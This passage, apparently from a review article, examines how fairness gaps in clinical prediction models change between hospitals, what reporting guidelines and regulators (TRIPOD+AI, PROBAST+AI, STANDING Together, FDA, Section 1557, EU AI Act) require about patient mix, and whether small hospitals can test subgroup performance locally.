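Average AUPRC across subgroups rose from 0.37 to 0.53 while AUROC fell. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so the model's AUPRC went from about 2.5 times the random level to about 1.5 times. Judged by AUPRC alone, the model would seem to work better for veterans.

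The new element in the study is net benefit, a measure of whether acting on a model does more good than harm. At a threshold t,

net benefit = share of patients correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged × t / (1 − t).

Net benefit weighs correct flags against false alarms at a rate set by the threshold, so flagging at 20% implies that one correct flag is worth four false alarms. The study compared standardised net benefit, which is net benefit divided by prevalence, across subgroups. It reports that among patients with earlier opioid use, the threshold at which flagging everybody stops being worthwhile moved from about 0.2 at Stanford to about 0.5 among veterans, and it counts this shift as a fairness problem. But the shift follows from the prevalence and would have occurred with any model, including a perfect one. If p is the prevalence and t is the threshold, flagging everybody has a net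 benefit of p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is zero when t = p. The shift therefore shows that about half of these veterans went on to prolonged use.

Retraining on veterans raised the AUROC to 0.82, but the gap between patients with and without earlier opioid use remained. The paper suggests separate models for the two groups. On the same outside patients, switching from the original regression to a model built from many decision trees widened the gaps for sex and obesity and narrowed them for depression and ethnicity.

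### Whether the patient mix is responsible

In each of these studies, something else changed along with the demographic mix, and in two of them the analysts also moved the threshold.

| Study | What changed besides the mix | Threshold at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Röösli and colleagues | Death rates within ethnic groups, missing measurements, period | Kept at 0.5, with subgroups compared on measures that need no threshold |
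| Singh and colleagues | Vital signs and laboratory results | Reset to the test hospital's death rate |
| Schrouff and colleagues | Diagnoses and images, or chronic illnesses and treatments | No reset reported |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Prevalence and images | Reset for each dataset |
| Naderalvojoud and colleagues | Outcome rate more than doubled | AUROC comparisons need none |

The studies show that a fairness gap measured at one hospital is a poor predictor of the gap at another. The skin model's age gap is the strongest example. The studies do not show that a different patient mix caused the change. Mathematically, a change in subgroup proportions alone cannot change the gap if the model and threshold stay fixed.

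The mix of ages and illnesses within each subgroup can still affect the gap between subgroups. An analyst can test for this by keeping the threshold fixed and weighting each subgroup at the new hospital to match the ages and illnesses of the same subgroup at the original hospital. If the gap is 2 points at the original hospital and 10 points at the new one, and weighting reduces the second figure to 3, then age and illness account for 7 of the 8 points of change. The remaining point could come from differences in equipment or labelling, or from chance.

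Most of the data for such an analysis already exist. MIMIC, eICU and CheXpert all record age and sex, so a team that has moved a model between them needs only to publish the results by subgroup and age band at one fixed threshold. The obstacle is usually too few patients. With 33 deaths among Black patients at Stanford, even three age bands would have only about 11 deaths each.

A hospital that is about to use a model needs to know the size of the gap among its own patients, which a local test can measure without identifying the cause. A developer who wants to narrow the gap needs to know the cause, because collecting more patients from a small group won't fix a missing measurement or a different scanner.

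Performance gaps between groups do not always change when a model moves to another hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports a fairness audit at every participating site for a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures from that pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Sepsis was more common in older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients. If performance depends on how common sepsis is, the gap between the sexes could still be wider at a site where sepsis is rarer among women than elsewhere, even though the model had not changed.

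## What guidelines and regulators ask about patient mix

A fairness gap measured at one hospital does not reliably predict the gap at another, so readers of a subgroup comparison need to know which patients it covers. Six documents set out what researchers, manufacturers or hospitals should do about this. They differ on whether the subgroup mix of the training and test cohorts must be stated, whether a target population must be named, and whether gaps need an adjustment or an uncertainty estimate before they are compared.

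### Guidelines for researchers

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. It replaced a 2015 version written mainly for regression models. Authors should describe the target population and each cohort's source, representativeness and demographics. When they test a model, they should also show how the evaluation patients compare with the development patients. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and say whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups, which could reveal annotation shift.

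The checklist does not require authors to give an interval for the gap itself. It also does not require them to adjust anything, because it covers reporting and "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". A paper could report an 8-point gap that age explains entirely and still meet every item.

Collins and colleagues warn that if the evaluation data do not represent the target population, accuracy figures for subgroups could be "biased and misleading". This is true when the patients within a subgroup are unrepresentative, for example when the Black patients in the test data are younger than those the model will serve, but not when only the subgroups' proportions differ, as in a pure demographic shift.

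*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for judging a study, not just for checking its reporting. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. Each set asks whether the choice of patients produced a representative dataset. The assessor, not the study's author, defines the population of interest, so a reviewer in Boston and one in Singapore could reach different verdicts on whether the same study applies to their patients.

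Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, which is systematic error, from imprecision, which comes from small samples. A sensitivity based on five deaths can be unbiased and still be almost useless to a hospital. Their tool includes a question on whether the sample size was reasonable, but it is unclear from the wording whether this means the whole cohort or each subgroup. None of the 34 questions mentions subgroup gaps by name, but the guidance on answering them addresses fairness.

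The STANDING Together recommendations, published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), cover the data themselves, with 18 recommendations for people who compile datasets and 11 for people who use them. Compilers should describe the groups in the data, name any that are missing, and give the proportion of entries recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", with reasons if possible. For MIMIC-III, readers would then learn that most of the "other" group are people whose ethnicity nobody recorded.

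Dataset users should identify the groups at risk "in advance", which makes it harder to search dozens of subgroups and present the largest gap as the planned comparison. They should also use data that appropriately represent the intended use population, and report where the data fall short. The recommendations are voluntary, though Alderman and colleagues note that funders and regulators could make them compulsory.

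### Government rules

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers describe the age, sex, race, ethnicity and illnesses of the patients in both the training and the test data. It also recommends that they explain how these patients represent the intended use population, and "highlight and justify" differences between the two datasets. Under the draft, test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. It suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and advises against relying on one.

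Manufacturers should plan subgroup analyses by demographic group, disease, site, equipment and other confounding factors. Reporting results separately by race and by age can help reveal possible confounding, but it doesn't show how large the racial gap would be among patients of the same age.

The statistical standard depends on what the manufacturer claims. A specific claim about a subgroup needs a statistically significant result from enough patients. Without such a claim, the manufacturer needs only "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup", which may give figures too imprecise to reveal a gap. Statistical significance is also the wrong test for a claim that a model works equally well for two groups, because a small study will usually find no significant difference. The manufacturer would need to show that the gap is smaller than some limit. For a limit of 10 percentage points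 and a sensitivity of 75%, that takes roughly 320 deaths in each group, even if the true gap is zero.

The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements. Under a related FDA guidance that is already final, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can seek advance approval for planned changes to a model. An update can change the error rates in every subgroup, so a fairness claim should name the model version it describes.

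Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive US federal money, as most hospitals do. A 2024 rule applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule does not require a cohort description, a target population or a statistical comparison.

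The duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, which reveal little about its errors. A model without race as an input can still infer it from vital signs or X-rays and perform unequally across groups. The general ban on discrimination covers such a model, but a hospital that searches only for tools with race among the inputs would miss it.

Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, which include much medical software. Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and suited to the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must take account of the geographical setting, which matters for a model trained only in Boston and sold in Europe. They must also look for biases and, under strict conditions, may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct those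 biases. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" or specify how to compare groups.

Article 10 does not yet apply to medical devices. It was originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that to August 2028.

| | Subgroup mix of both cohorts | Target population | Adjustment or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
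| TRIPOD+AI | Yes, with a comparison | Yes | Intervals for each subgroup, no adjustment |
| PROBAST+AI | Assessor judges whether each is representative | Assessor defines it | Assessor judges the sample size |
| STANDING Together | Yes, for each dataset | Yes | No method in the documentation items |
| FDA draft | Yes, with differences justified | Yes | Significance for specific subgroup claims |
| Section 1557 rule | No | No | No |
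| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Must be representative, no set breakdown | Follows from the intended purpose | Check for bias, no set method |

### One MIMIC claim against the checklists

Al Noman and colleagues reported that their adjusted mortality model correctly predicted 80.5% of deaths among Black patients and 74.7% among White patients at a threshold of 0.5. This claim already includes a measure, two subgroups, a threshold and an evaluation cohort.

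To meet TRIPOD+AI, the study would also need to state its target population and report the patient mix in each cohort. The target population could be future intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess or adults in US intensive care generally, but the evidence is much weaker for the second. Black patients made up 20% of the balanced training sample but only about 11% of the test patients. This shift does not distort the subgroup comparison, but readers need to know the mix to interpret the overall results.

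The paper would also have to report confidence intervals for both groups. An interval for the gap, which the checklist does not mention, would show that the data are consistent with better performance in either group. Under the FDA draft, a manufacturer could not use this result to claim better performance for Black patients. The test data also came from the same hospital as the training data. Under STANDING Together, the paper would also report the share of "Other" patients whose ethnicity is unknown. Section 1557 would require a US hospital using the model to identify it as a tool that takes ethnicity as an input.

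The most useful addition would be an age-adjusted gap, with the number of deaths in each age band. The MIMIC records include age, so this would need no new data, though with 41 deaths among Black patients, the intervals would be wide in every band.

### How often studies and devices comply

Public documents about approved devices rarely describe the patients. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. The documents gave patients' race or ethnicity for only 3.6% of the devices, and gave no patient ages for 81.6%.

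A later audit, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. Of those 505, 28.7% provided data by sex and 23.2% addressed age subgroups, or about 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

Both audits relied on public information, and manufacturers may have given the FDA analyses that were never made public. The figures show what a hospital can find out before buying a device, not how much testing took place. Both audits also cover devices authorised before the January 2025 draft, so they cannot show whether it has changed anything. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short public summary of a device's data and performance, which could make some of the missing information public if manufacturers adopt it.

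Collins and colleagues cite reviews that found prediction studies "incompletely reported with key details missing", and Moons and colleagues cite reviews that rated most studies of AI models at high risk of bias. Most of the work reviewed predates the new checklists. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduces a system for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist, which should make later comparisons between fields more reliable.

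A high score would not make a fairness claim sound, but better reporting helps other people to find its problems.

### Whether every hospital should test locally

The case for local testing depends on how often fairness results change between sites, as the skin model's age gap did between the United States and Colombia. A manufacturer's average across three sites could miss such a change. In its draft, the FDA says that testing before sale may not fully control the risks, because patients and practice change, and it describes monitoring plans that track patient demographics and disease prevalence. But the agency generally does not require such a plan for devices cleared because they resemble one already on the market.

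A small hospital, however, may be unable to measure the gap at all. If 500 patients a year qualify for a mortality model, 10% of them die, and 10% of the patients are Black, the hospital records about five deaths among Black patients each year. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point gap in sensitivity, it would need 150 to 180 such deaths. Collecting them would take at least 30 years, and the model, the treatments and the patients would all have changed by then.

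A compulsory test after one year could do harm. If the model caught 75% of deaths among Black patients, about one in ten hospitals with five such deaths would see it catch two or fewer and might abandon a useful tool. About one in four would see it catch all five and conclude that there was no problem. Paying to assemble records and hire analysts would also be hardest for the hospitals that learn least from the test.

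Almost any hospital can compare its patients' ages, ethnic groups and missing measurements with those of the development cohort before it switches the model on, and can see within weeks what share of each subgroup the model flags. But the hospital above would need three or four years to detect a 10-point gap in false-alarm rates, say 20% against 30%, because it has about 45 Black survivors a year.

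Measuring missed deaths requires data pooled from several hospitals. Hospitals that use the same model could send counts of deaths and missed deaths, by subgroup and age band, to the manufacturer or a shared research centre. A supplier has already assembled records from many hospitals in the eICU database. Pooling assumes that the model behaves similarly at the participating hospitals, and it can hide a problem at one of them. Analysts could look for hospitals whose results differ by more than chance would explain, but they could rarely confirm a problem at a very small hospital.

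Under the Section 1557 rule, regulators can consider a hospital's size and resources when they judge whether its efforts were reasonable, but the rule does not require manufacturers to share the data that hospitals need. A workable rule would require basic checks from every hospital and make the manufacturer responsible for pooled subgroup testing, because the manufacturer profits from every site and knows how the model was built.
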